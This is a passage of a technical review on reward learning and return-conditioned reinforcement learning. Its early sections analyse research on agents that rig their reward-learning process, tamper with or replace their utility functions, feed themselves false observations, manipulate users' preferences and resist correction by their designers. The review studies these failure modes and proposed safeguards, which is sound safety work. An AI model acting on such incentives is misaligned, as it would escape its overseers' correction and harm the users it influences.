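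| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Visit nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Visit the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Visit the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother always says "banker", the standard agent still walks over to ask her a pointless question. Its reward function changes only when it hears her answer, so it takes four extra steps to visit her. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions.

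When both parents would say doctor, an agent that asked would be left with the doctor function and could earn at most 0.9, even with no penalty for asking. If it doesn't ask, it keeps the even mixture and scores 4.9, which is half of the 10 for the money minus 0.1 for the step. This is the clearest case of an easier objective replacing a harder one, because the agent's own score is more than five times the counterfactual agent's while its true reward is negative.

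With all four pairs equally likely, the standard agent visits the father because he is closer. When the parents agree, its average reward is 5.2. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and its reward is −0.3, the penalty for the walk. Its overall average is 2.45. So an agent with an unriggable process can still lose half the reward when the easiest source of instructions to reach is the wrong one.

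### The envelope and what it presupposes

The counterfactual agent is one example of a general fix, which is to define the objective by something the agent cannot change. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize whatever reward function will be in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself. It cannot change the objective this way if the instruction refers to what was in the envelope an hour ago, or to what would have been there an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still tamper with the envelope, but it could not learn from its own note what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

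To apply the repair to any learning process, the designer chooses a default policy π₀ and defines

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h), summed over all histories h.

The agent then uses its real experience only to find out about μ, and therefore about what it would have learned by following the default, so the result is uninfluenceable by construction.

Which answer counts as correct depends on the default. In the gridworld, the mother's answer was correct because the default was to walk to the mother. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the target. The agent must also be able to work out what would have happened under the default. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this requires causes that the agent can learn about and that work the same way in the actual and the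 hypothetical world. They also note that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default. And it may still use unacceptable means to get information, such as interrogating the user by force.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing rigging therefore means deciding a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

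A reply posted under *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that uninfluenceability misses the real danger. An agent might have a single fixed reward function that counts how often its human teacher smiles. The agent can't change that function, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has an incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The objection is correct as far as it goes, because uninfluenceability prevents the agent from manipulating the choice of reward function but doesn't ensure that the function is a good one.

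### Judging the future by the present goal

An agent might also change its goal directly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess program that plays through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, one command replaces the program's utility function, the rule it uses to evaluate outcomes, with one that always returns 1. Whether the program uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

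| Type of agent | Judges future outcomes by | Assumes its future actions will follow | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy | Switches to a function that always returns 1 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes, and resists correction |

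The switch is optimal for the hedonistic agent whatever its original goal. If it discounts each later step by a factor γ, a constant utility of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. The realistic agent foresees that after the switch it would have no reason to win at chess. That would be a loss by its current utility function, so it leaves the function unchanged. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that all optimal policies of a realistic agent are safe in this sense, however it breaks ties.

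The child who asks the mother in order to become a banker reasons like the hedonistic agent, because it counts the reward it would get as a banker. The realistic agent, however, will resist its designers' attempts to fix the mistake if they gave it the wrong utility function. If learning changes its utility function, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for a way to avoid this. In their gridworld, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both to +1 and collects everything.

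The alternative is *current-reward-function optimization*. At time k, the agent evaluates its whole plan with the reward function it has at that moment, so it maximizes Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where S is the state of the world and Θ the setting of the reward function. Such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks if it takes future changes to its reward function into account, because a correction would spoil its current plan. If it plans as if its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

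This last result requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that it score states of the world rather than its own future settings. The tradeoff is that an agent with no interest in protecting its reward function will not protect it from accidents either.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites both papers by Everitt and his coauthors for the claim that an agent has a "formally derived" incentive to modify any human oversight that obstructs it. That overstates the 2019 result, which is that an ordinary reinforcement learner *may* have such an incentive. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues stress that their diagrams can rule out incentives but cannot show that one exists.

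An agent that can't change its reward function may still be able to change the observations that function evaluates. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) imagines a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. A reinforcement learner uses the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is 0.5, and may use it at lower probabilities. Agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs also use the box. Only an agent built to gain knowledge avoids it, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. If the environment can also alter the agent's code, the reinforcement learner can end up behaving like an agent whose only aim is to survive, since it must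 stay intact to keep collecting its false reward.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues favor rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the world rather than its raw observations. The agent would then get no reward for a picture of a diamond taped over its camera, if it knows that it is seeing a picture and the reward function can interpret its beliefs correctly.

### When the user's wants can change

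The parents in Armstrong and colleagues' example have fixed answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to people whose preferences change, partly because of the AI. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates seeing them at −100 at first, but they turn him into a believer, and he then rates seeing them at +100 each time. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead.

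Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but it would also keep him a believer if he started as one. Another option, closer to the counterfactual repair, is to use the preferences he would have had if the system had done nothing. The system then can't help him improve his preferences. This option can also fail in another of their examples, where Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. Left alone, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. A system that serves the preferences he would have if left alone pushes him into a life he dislikes.

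Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Each one either leaves some incentive for unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Making a system short-sighted is not a complete solution either, because clickbait attracts clicks immediately and erodes trust later.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats several of these repairs as cases of one idea, in which the agent maximizes its objective without counting effects that pass through some delicate part of the world, such as the user's preferences. The agent then has no reason to manipulate that part, but also no reason to be careful with it.

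### Where trained networks fit

Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that knows its own learning process and uses that knowledge to choose the best policy. Few trained networks fit that description, and even the paper's gridworld agents didn't fully fit it. They learned the pointless question and the refusal to ask by trial and error, through Q-learning, because the training score used whichever reward function the agent had ended up with.

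This suggests less demanding conditions. The system's actions must affect which objective applies, the update must credit those actions with the resulting score, and training must try them often enough. The gridworld had only 36 states, which made the last condition easy to meet. A language model that writes its own rubric meets the first condition, and it meets the second if the rubric receives gradient from the score. Training can then favor the same choice the hedonistic agent makes, even if the model has no foresight.

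A reward model that stays frozen during training does not meet the first condition, but the problem can return if developers later retrain it on people's reactions to the system's outputs. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training language models on human feedback to an objective that judges everything by the person's final preferences. People rate a reply after reading it, so a reply that only persuades them it is good can get as high a rating as a good one.

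Some proposals would meet the first condition by design. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a plan for a reward network that takes the agent's interactions with its user as input. If the user wanted to get fitter, the network might compute a reward from heart rate, sleep and step counts. The process would be riggable if the agent could talk the user into a less ambitious goal and the network then rewarded the agent for meeting it.

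The theory is less reliable where its predictions depend on foresight. A network that was never corrected in training has received no reward for avoiding correction, although a capable model might still work out that correction would interfere with its goal. The theorem about realistic agents also does not show that a network's goals will survive training. Everitt, Filan and colleagues do not count ordinary learning updates as self-modification, because the agent follows one fixed learning rule throughout.

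Current-reward-function optimization has a plausible counterpart for a model that writes rubrics, which is to score each new answer with a rubric from before the latest update. Writing a vaguer rubric would then raise the model's score only if it led to answers that the older rubric also favored. But if the older rubric was wrong, the model keeps working to satisfy it, which is the same drawback the realistic agent has.

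## Models that predict a target return and then act on it

The gridworld agents could change which reward function applied to them. Simpler systems keep the reward function fixed and choose only how much reward to aim for.

### Turning the return into an input

Most reinforcement learning methods search for actions that lead to high returns. Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the return as an input instead. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning. If an agent once took an action and then collected a return of 7 over the next 20 steps, that action was evidently useful for collecting 7 in 20 steps, whether or not 7 is a good return. The agent can therefore train on the record as an example of how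 to obey the command "collect 7 in 20 steps". This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce known answers.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed collections of recorded play, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They write each record as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is a state, a is an action, and R is the *return-to-go*, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the record. Because each R comes before the action, the network can use it when it predicts the action.

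At run time the future rewards don't exist yet, so a person supplies the first R as a target. The network takes the target and the state and produces an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. The program then subtracts the reward from the target. If the target was 10 and the first action earned 3, the target for the second action is 7.

This method averaged 74.7 across nine datasets of simulated robot movement, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Plain imitation of the same records averaged 46.4. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best records, which did about as well as using a target when data was plentiful. Much of the target's benefit therefore seems to come from picking out the best records.

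In one of their examples, the model also generates the target. They trained it only on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step before the goal. At each node, the model then generated the highest return it predicted was possible and chose its next step based on that return. It still found shortest paths.

### A model that samples its own target

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, turned this into a general method. They trained one network on 41 Atari games, using records from agents at every stage of learning. A model that simply imitates these records reproduces a lot of beginner play, and choosing a good target return by hand would require knowing each game.

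Their sequence runs observation, return, action, reward. Since the return now comes after the observation, the network learns to predict it. Returns are whole numbers from −20 to 100, so each prediction is a list of 121 probabilities. During play, the system adjusts these probabilities in favor of high returns:

adjusted probability of R ∝ predicted probability of R × exp(κ × normalized R)

The normalized return runs from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest, and κ sets the strength of the tilt. With no change to training, the system samples a target from the adjusted probabilities, then an action given that target, and repeats both at the next step.

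Suppose the possible returns are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With κ = 3, the multipliers are 1, about 4.5 and about 20.

| Return | Predicted probability | Adjusted, κ = 3 | Adjusted, κ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

With κ = 0, the system would sample targets from its own predictions and, by the neutrality identity, behave like plain imitation. Lee and colleagues used κ = 10. The formula is the same as for the best selector under a KL penalty, with the return in place of attainability and κ in place of 1/β, so the tilt is a compromise between high targets and targets to which the network assigns high probability.

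The system reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of its game results, while the agents in its training data had reached 101%. Lee and colleagues compared it with an imitation model that had the same network but no return in its sequence. They report that the system with targets did better in 31 of the 41 games, though their table shows it with the higher average score in 35. It scored 290.6 in Breakout to the imitation model's 185.6, but only 5.0 in Bank Heist to the imitation model's 63.1.

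This comparison does not isolate the effect of the tilt, because the imitation model also never learned to predict returns. The exact form of the tilt seems to matter less than its direction. When Lee and colleagues drew 128 targets from the network's predictions and used the highest one, the results were similar.

### Why the targets do not get easier

In this loop, the selector is the return prediction and the tilt combined, and the generator is the action prediction. The selector is not rewarded for choosing a target that the generator then meets. The tilt is a fixed formula that favors high returns, which are usually harder to reach.

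Unlike a self-written rubric, the target also doesn't affect how the result is scored. A model that aims for 20 points in Breakout and reaches that target still scores only 20, so low targets would show up as low scores.

### Conditioning on luck

High targets can also do harm. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which always returns 5, and a gamble, which returns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. The training records contain both choices equally often.

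Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy that a perfectly trained network would learn as

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s),

where β is the policy that produced the records. The network picks each action as often as the records did, multiplied by how strongly the return points to that action. A return of 10 never followed the safe action, so a target of 10 always selects the gamble.

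| Target | Action selected | Chance of meeting the target | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gamble | 90% | 1 |
| 5 | Safe | 100% | 5 |
| 10 | Gamble | 10% | 1 |

The easiest target to reach is also the best one here, so a selector that picks attainable targets would do better than one that picks high targets.

If the system picks its own target by the tilted formula, an action's final probability is proportional to

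β(a | s) × average of exp(κ × normalized R) after that action.

The exponential gives most of the weight to rare, large returns. With κ = 3, the agent plays safe 61% of the time and averages 3.4, slightly better than the 3.0 it would get by imitating the records. Once κ exceeds about 4.4, the agent is more likely to gamble than to play safe. At κ = 10, it plays safe only 6% of the time and averages 1.25.

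The network chooses a target of 10 and then treats it as evidence that the gamble will pay off. *Shaking the foundations* describes this self-delusion.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested the problem on Connect Four. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. An agent can win reliably by playing well to the end, or quickly by stacking four pieces in that column if the opponent fails to block. The recorded wins include both kinds of game, so a network conditioned on winning may learn to imitate both.

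Randomness was probably a minor problem in the Atari results, because Lee and colleagues tested their system without "sticky actions", a common setting in which the game randomly repeats the previous action.

### When a high target works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far a perfectly trained policy can fall short of its target:

target − average return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

H is the number of steps, ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the fraction of records that reached the target. The bound also assumes that the program subtracts each reward from the target, as the Decision Transformer does. In a deterministic environment ε is zero, so the policy reaches any target that appears in the data, including the best possible return if it appears there. With even a little randomness, the policy becomes unreliable for rare targets because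 1/α is large.

Choosing a better target doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9, a bad one returns 1 with probability 0.1, and both return 0 otherwise. If the records contain the good action only 10% of the time, successes from each action make up 9% of all records. A network given a target of 1 then picks the good action half the time and averages 0.5, while always picking it would average 0.9. No other target does better, because the only other return in the data is 0.

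The method can fail on long tasks even without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe an environment where the better first choice leads to rewards of 1 that the recorded agent seldom collected, and the worse choice to rewards of 0.5 that it collected often. A total of 5 is about 98 times as likely after the worse choice, so a target of 5 favors that choice. Only a target above half the number of steps favors the better choice, and with 20 steps fewer than one record in ten billion reaches such a total.

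Methods that learn a value for each state and action avoid this problem because they can combine good steps from different records. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that these methods did far better than return-conditioned networks on mazes where the recorded agents wandered a lot. Return-conditioned networks did well on a task with few records but skilled demonstrators.

### Taking luck out of the return

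One fix is to replace each record's return with an average over chance outcomes. Štrupl and colleagues note that Schmidhuber's 2019 paper already suggested using expected returns in environments with randomness. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups the records so that a record's group gives no information about chance events, and assigns every record the average return of its group. In the example, records of the gamble would all get a return of 1, and records of the safe action a return of 5. The highest target in the data is then 5, and a model given that target takes the safe action.

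*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists two other approaches. Dichotomy of Control separates the parts of an outcome that an agent controls from the parts it doesn't, and ACT conditions on an action's advantage instead of the total return.

### Choosing a target that fits the data

Even where luck plays little part, a target can be too high for the network to interpret. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a low target may lead the agent to imitate mediocre play, while a very high one may lie outside the training data. According to Wang and colleagues, practitioners still generally set the first target above the theoretical maximum.

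In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) found this problem in the tilt that Lee and colleagues used. The tilt assumes a range of −20 to 100 for every game, but in some games no recorded episode came near 100. In two games they examined, the system could choose targets between 60 and 100 that never occurred in the data. Suppose the network gives a probability of 99% to a return of 40 and, by mistake, 1% to a return of 100. With κ = 10, the tilt multiplies the odds of 100 over 40 by e⁵, or about 148, so the tilt alone would make the system pick 100 about 60% of the time.

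The method replaces the exponential with a count from each game's records. For each return, it computes the fraction of episodes that came from the last tenth of an agent's training, which it treats as expert play. It also compares the network's predicted returns with the returns in the data and relies more on the data when the two disagree.

Neither change requires retraining. Together, they raised the average over the middle half of the results on 39 games from 1.35 to 1.73 times human performance, a gain of 28%. Scores rose by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four. The count alone raised the average to 1.61, and the correction to the predictions alone raised it only to 1.37.

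The original targets were too high to be useful. These changes make them more attainable, and game scores, which are an outside measure, went up, so this doesn't look like the start of easy-objective drift.

Other systems train a network to predict a suitable target. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two of them. The Autotuned Decision Transformer uses learned estimates of how valuable states and actions are. Reinformer uses *expectile regression*, which finds a kind of average that weights errors on one side more heavily than those on the other. If results above the average get 90% of the weight and results below it 10%, the average for the records in the example is 5, the best target. If the weights are 99% and 1%, it is 8.8, higher than the safe action ever returns. The weighting therefore plays much the same role as κ and can reintroduce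 the luck problem.

### Whether the policy follows its target

These choices matter only if the target affects the network's actions. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that the original Decision Transformer cannot match its actual return to the target, and trains a modified network to reduce the gap.

In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) measured this gap for several systems on nine robot-movement datasets. They varied the target in regular steps and ran each policy 30 times per target. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, several systems behaved almost identically whatever the target was.

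Q-Align DT uses a *Q-function*, a learned estimate of the return that follows an action. During training, it raises or lowers the target return slightly and penalizes the network only if the estimated value of the network's action moves in the opposite direction.

| System | Typical gap between target and result | Sum of scores on nine datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Transformer | 21.39 | 685.4 |
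| QT | 34.22 | 808.6 |
| QCS | 32.81 | 812.3 |
| Q-Align DT | 9.01 | 856.9 |

QT and QCS get higher returns than the Decision Transformer but match their targets less closely, because they push actions toward the highest estimated value even when the target is low. Q-Align DT improved both returns and target-matching. Yang and Zhang also tested it on running at a requested speed, a task it had not been trained on, and controlled it only by changing the target return. It scored −142.3, compared with −764.6 for the Decision Transformer (higher is better).

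*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that samples several targets near the requested one, generates an action for each, and takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the request. If the estimates are true averages, this also helps the system avoid actions that reach the target only by luck. With a request of 10, the safe action's value of 5 is closer than the gamble's value of 1. But sampling only targets close to 10 might never produce the safe action as a candidate.

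A policy that ignores its target also makes the own-objective score meaningless. If a selector learned to predict the return such a policy would get anyway, the policy would meet every target without changing its behavior.

### Retraining on its own play

So far the network has learned from a fixed set of records. In upside-down reinforcement learning and the later Online Decision Transformer, the agent also plays, adds its own games to the data and trains again. The selector then learns from results that its earlier targets helped to produce.

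The new records contain the return the agent actually received rather than the target it was aiming for. An episode that misses its target therefore becomes an accurate example of how to get a lower return, and the agent gets no credit for meeting an easy target.

If a system like the one Lee and colleagues built were retrained in this way, the tilt would compound. If the returns are again 0, 0.5 and 1, with κ = 3, and the agent always reaches its target, the shares after one round are 0.15, 0.34 and 0.51. The retrained network predicts those shares, and a second tilt changes them to 0.01, 0.13 and 0.86. The same kind of repeated selection produces easy-objective drift, but here it favors high returns instead of high attainability.

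Errors can also compound with retraining. In the choice between the safe action and the gamble, each round of retraining with κ = 3 multiplies the odds of playing safe by about 1.5, which gradually corrects the policy. With κ = 10, each round divides those odds by about 15. After two rounds the agent almost always gambles and averages barely more than 1, even though it has now recorded many more losses than wins.

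Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated training with commands that specify a goal and a number of steps converges to optimal behavior in deterministic environments. In nearly deterministic environments, the results stay close to optimal under certain conditions, such as having only one optimal policy. A version that mixes in some random actions, similar to the Online Decision Transformer, does not need those conditions. In noisier environments, a tiny shift in the probabilities can abruptly change how often the agent reaches its goals. The proofs cover small, finite environments and do not account for the errors of real neural networks.

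Targets that are too high can also stop progress. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) analyzes what happens when the target is far above what the current policy can earn. The agent is unlikely to produce games with high actual returns, so the new data does little to help it improve.

The drift toward easy targets would return if developers kept the chosen target in each record and trained only on games that met it, because easy targets are met more often. An agent that can only gamble and starts out aiming for 0 and 10 equally often would aim for 0 in 90% of its games after one round of this training. Its average return would still be 1.

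## Relabeling what happened as what was intended

An agent trained by upside-down reinforcement learning records the return it actually got, so an attempt that misses its target is still a correct example of how to get that return. *Hindsight relabeling* applies the same idea to goals. It records the outcome an attempt reached as if it had been the goal, and trains on the relabeled attempt. For example, if a robot tries to push a puck to one spot on a table and the puck stops at another, the attempt still shows one way to get the puck to the second spot.

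An attempt always meets its relabeled goal, so the own-objective score on relabeled data is always perfect and therefore uninformative. Only a test on goals set in advance can show whether the agent has learned anything.

### Two ways to learn from a relabeled attempt

Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) in 2017. As Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, HER changes what goes into the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which an agent learns:

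1. The agent receives a goal g and acts toward it.
2. The program stores every step with g and the reward it earned under g.
3. It stores the same steps again with a new goal g′, a state that the agent reached later in the episode, and recomputes the reward for g′.
4. The agent learns a Q-function, Q(s, a, g), from both kinds of record.

The reward is 0 if a step ends within a small distance of the goal and −1 otherwise. Without relabeling, an agent that never reaches its goals receives −1 at every step and has little to learn from.

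The stored actions came from a policy aiming at g, so HER needs an *off-policy* method, which can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another. The goal must also not affect how the world responds. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) further assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that the program can determine which single goal a given state achieves.

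Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which Dibya Ghosh and colleagues proposed, does without the reward and the Q-function. It pairs each state and action with a state reached later in the same episode, and trains the policy to maximize

average of log π(aₜ | sₜ, g′), where g′ is the later state.

The new policy then collects more episodes, and the process repeats.

GCSL and HER treat poor actions differently. Suppose an agent wanders for ten steps to reach a square three steps away. GCSL trains on the first step of the detour as a correct step toward that square. HER gives the detour a return of −9 (ignoring discounting). If other records include the direct route, which has a return of −2, the Q-function will assign the direct route a higher value.

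Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found that Q-learning did better than imitation on relabeled data. Adding an imitation term to Q-learning made it worse, and the term helped only when they restricted it to actions that, by the Q-function's estimate, brought the agent closer to the goal. Their explanation is that a recorded action is a reliable example of how to reach the next state, but often a poor example of how to reach a state many steps later.

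### When a goal met by construction misleads

Relabeling can also do harm when luck affects the outcome. For example, a single choice may have two possible goals, A and B. Action a always reaches A, while action b reaches B half the time and A otherwise. The best policy takes a when the goal is A and b when the goal is B, so it succeeds at A every time and at B half the time.

Start with this policy and command the two goals equally often. Out of 100 attempts, 50 use a and reach A, 25 use b and reach B, and 25 use b and reach A. Relabeling assigns goal A to all 75 attempts that ended there, a third of which used b. A policy that imitates them exactly will take b a third of the time when the goal is A, so its success at A falls from 1 to

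2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

Every record is accurate, but the records for A include the 25 times b reached A by luck and leave out the 25 times it didn't, because those were relabeled with goal B. If b always reached B, relabeling would do no harm here.

Repeating the process makes the policy worse each time:

| Round | How often the policy takes b when the goal is A | Success at A | Success at B | Average |
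| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 33% | 83% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 83% | 58% | 50% | 54% |

After n rounds, the policy for A takes b with probability n/(n + 2), so success at A approaches one half.

HER can produce a related error. After the first 100 attempts, every stored record of b under goal A is a success, so the Q-function rates a and b equally. However, HER also keeps each attempt under its original goal. Once the agent tries b for A and ends up at B, the buffer contains a failure, and the Q-function rates a above b. The relabeled successes still keep the estimate for b above its true value of one half.

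Scoring every attempt against every goal removes this bias. Then b has 25 successes and 25 failures at A, which gives the right value. LEO, a method from Matthews and colleagues, does this with a network that outputs values for all goals at once. They designed it to extract more information from each step, not to correct for luck. On a game benchmark with 512 goals, LEO ran 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, while relabeling each step 512 times was 264 times slower than LEO. LEO beat the usual goal-conditioned networks on the 512 goals but not on a smaller set of 136. It helped on hard goals and sometimes hurt on easy ones, but training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it largely fixed the problem on easy goals.

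### Averaging, then reweighting

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the loss in general terms. They study any method that labels experience with its outcome and then imitates it, which covers GCSL and also return-conditioned models. They show that such a method amounts to two steps. The first averages the policies for all the goals:

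β(a | s) = Σ p(g | s) β(a | s, g), summed over all goals g.

Here β(a | s, g) is the policy that collected the data, and p(g | s) is how often the agent was pursuing g when it was in state s. The second step reweights this average:

π(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) β(a | s).

Q(s, a, g) is the discounted chance of reaching g after action a if the agent then follows the averaged policy. The formula is the same as the one for return-conditioned networks, with a goal in place of the return.

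In the A/B example, the averaged policy takes each action half the time, which lowers success at goal A from 100% to 75%. For goal A, the Q-values are 1 for a and 1/2 for b, so reweighting makes a twice as likely as b. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that reweighting never does worse than the averaged policy, and here it raises success at A to 83%, still below the original 100%.

The paper's counterexample has one state, a continuous range of actions and two equally common tasks. One round of relabeling and imitation lowers the return by about 13%. The paper derives three negative results from this example: the method can miss the best policy, it can produce a policy worse than the one that collected the data, and repeating it can lower performance at every round. More data or a larger network would not help, since the proofs assume exact learning.

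Averaging hurts when goals share states but need different actions in them. If the goals take the agent through different states, there is nothing to average, and if they call for similar actions, pooling the data gives better estimates. The harm can be worse when one goal dominates. In a small navigation task, Eysenbach and colleagues commanded one goal nine times as often as the other. The agent learned a nearly optimal policy for the common goal but not for the rare one, because the averaged policy mostly headed for the common goal.

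### Undoing the average

Their remedy is to train a second policy, π_N(a | s), that imitates all the recorded actions without seeing the goal. Dividing by it cancels the average:

new policy ∝ [π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)] × β(a | s, g).

The ratio in brackets is proportional to the Q-value, so each goal's policy now improves from its own starting point. In the A/B example, the ratio is 4/3 for a and 2/3 for b. Since the original policy for A never took b, the new one doesn't either. A policy already damaged by one round of relabeling would recover, because each normalized round doubles the odds of a over b. One such round would raise its success at A from 83% to 90%.

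Besides this division, the proof of convergence requires finitely many states, actions and goals, and exact learning at every round. It also requires a filter that lets an attempt at one goal serve as an example for another only if the two goals' policies would have produced it with nearly equal probability (a ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε). The final policy's return is then within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

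This guarantee is weak because, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bound is 180ε, which is informative only if ε is below about 0.006. A filter that strict would rule out most sharing between goals that need different behavior. In the A/B example, it would discard every attempt at B that ended at A, since the policy for A never takes b.

Eysenbach and colleagues left the filter out of their main experiments. On the tasks from the original GCSL work, normalization improved results by a median of 3%. When they skewed the data so that 95% of the recorded actions were deliberately not the ones a trained policy preferred, the median improvement was 149%. When they instead drew goals from a narrow part of the usual range, it was 62%. Plain relabeling therefore seems to work well when goals and actions are spread evenly, as they were in the original tasks.

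### Pursuing one goal at a time

Averaging also disappears if the agent pursues only one goal while collecting data. The method then reduces to the selection update for successful attempts, which Russo calls success conditioning. An agent that always aims for A and starts with an even choice between a and b succeeds 75% of the time at first, then 83%, 90% and 94% after successive updates.

Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. It is the solution to a constrained problem: improve the policy as much as possible, to a first approximation, while limiting its χ² divergence from the old one. This divergence is

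χ² = Σ old(a) × (new(a)/old(a) − 1)², summed over all actions a,

and it heavily penalizes giving much probability to actions that were once rare. At each state, it also equals the relative improvement expected from the new choice of action. In the first round for A, both are 1/9: success rises from 3/4 to 5/6, and each action's probability changes by a third of its old value. A developer can therefore estimate how much a round helped by comparing the two policies, without running the new one.

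These results hold for success as the training defines it. If training uses a substitute criterion, such as an objective the model chose itself, the true gain equals the gain from using the right criterion multiplied by two factors. The first is how sharply the substitute separates actions compared with the right criterion. The second is the correlation, across actions, between their advantages under the two criteria. If this correlation is negative, the chosen actions get worse by the right criterion while success on the substitute rises.

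For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best policy grows only with log(1/ε). For longer tasks, Brun and Sun prove a bound that grows as (1/ε)ᵖ, where p depends on the problem. If γ is 0.9 and the best action in the worst state is initially worth half the maximum, their formula gives p ≈ 98. Typical problems may need far fewer rounds than this worst-case bound, but it gives little practical assurance about speed. Neither result covers an agent that pools its attempts at several goals.

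### Whether the goals get easier

So far, the A/B example has used both goals equally often. Suppose the system instead draws its next goals from the outcomes it has achieved. Of the first 100 attempts, 75 ended at A, so A's share of the goals rises from 50% to 75%. In the next 100 attempts, 75 aim for A, of which 50 take a and 25 take b. The 25 that aim for B all take b. The system again uses each action 50 times and reaches A 75 times, so A's share stays at 75% from then on. This is another case of the neutrality identity, because the goals now have the distribution that the system's own behavior produced.

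The drift therefore stops after one step, but it distorts the score. With an equal mix of goals, relabeling lowered average success from 75% to 67%. The new mix is easier, so average success returns to 75%, even though the policy is still worse at A than it was at the start and no better at B.

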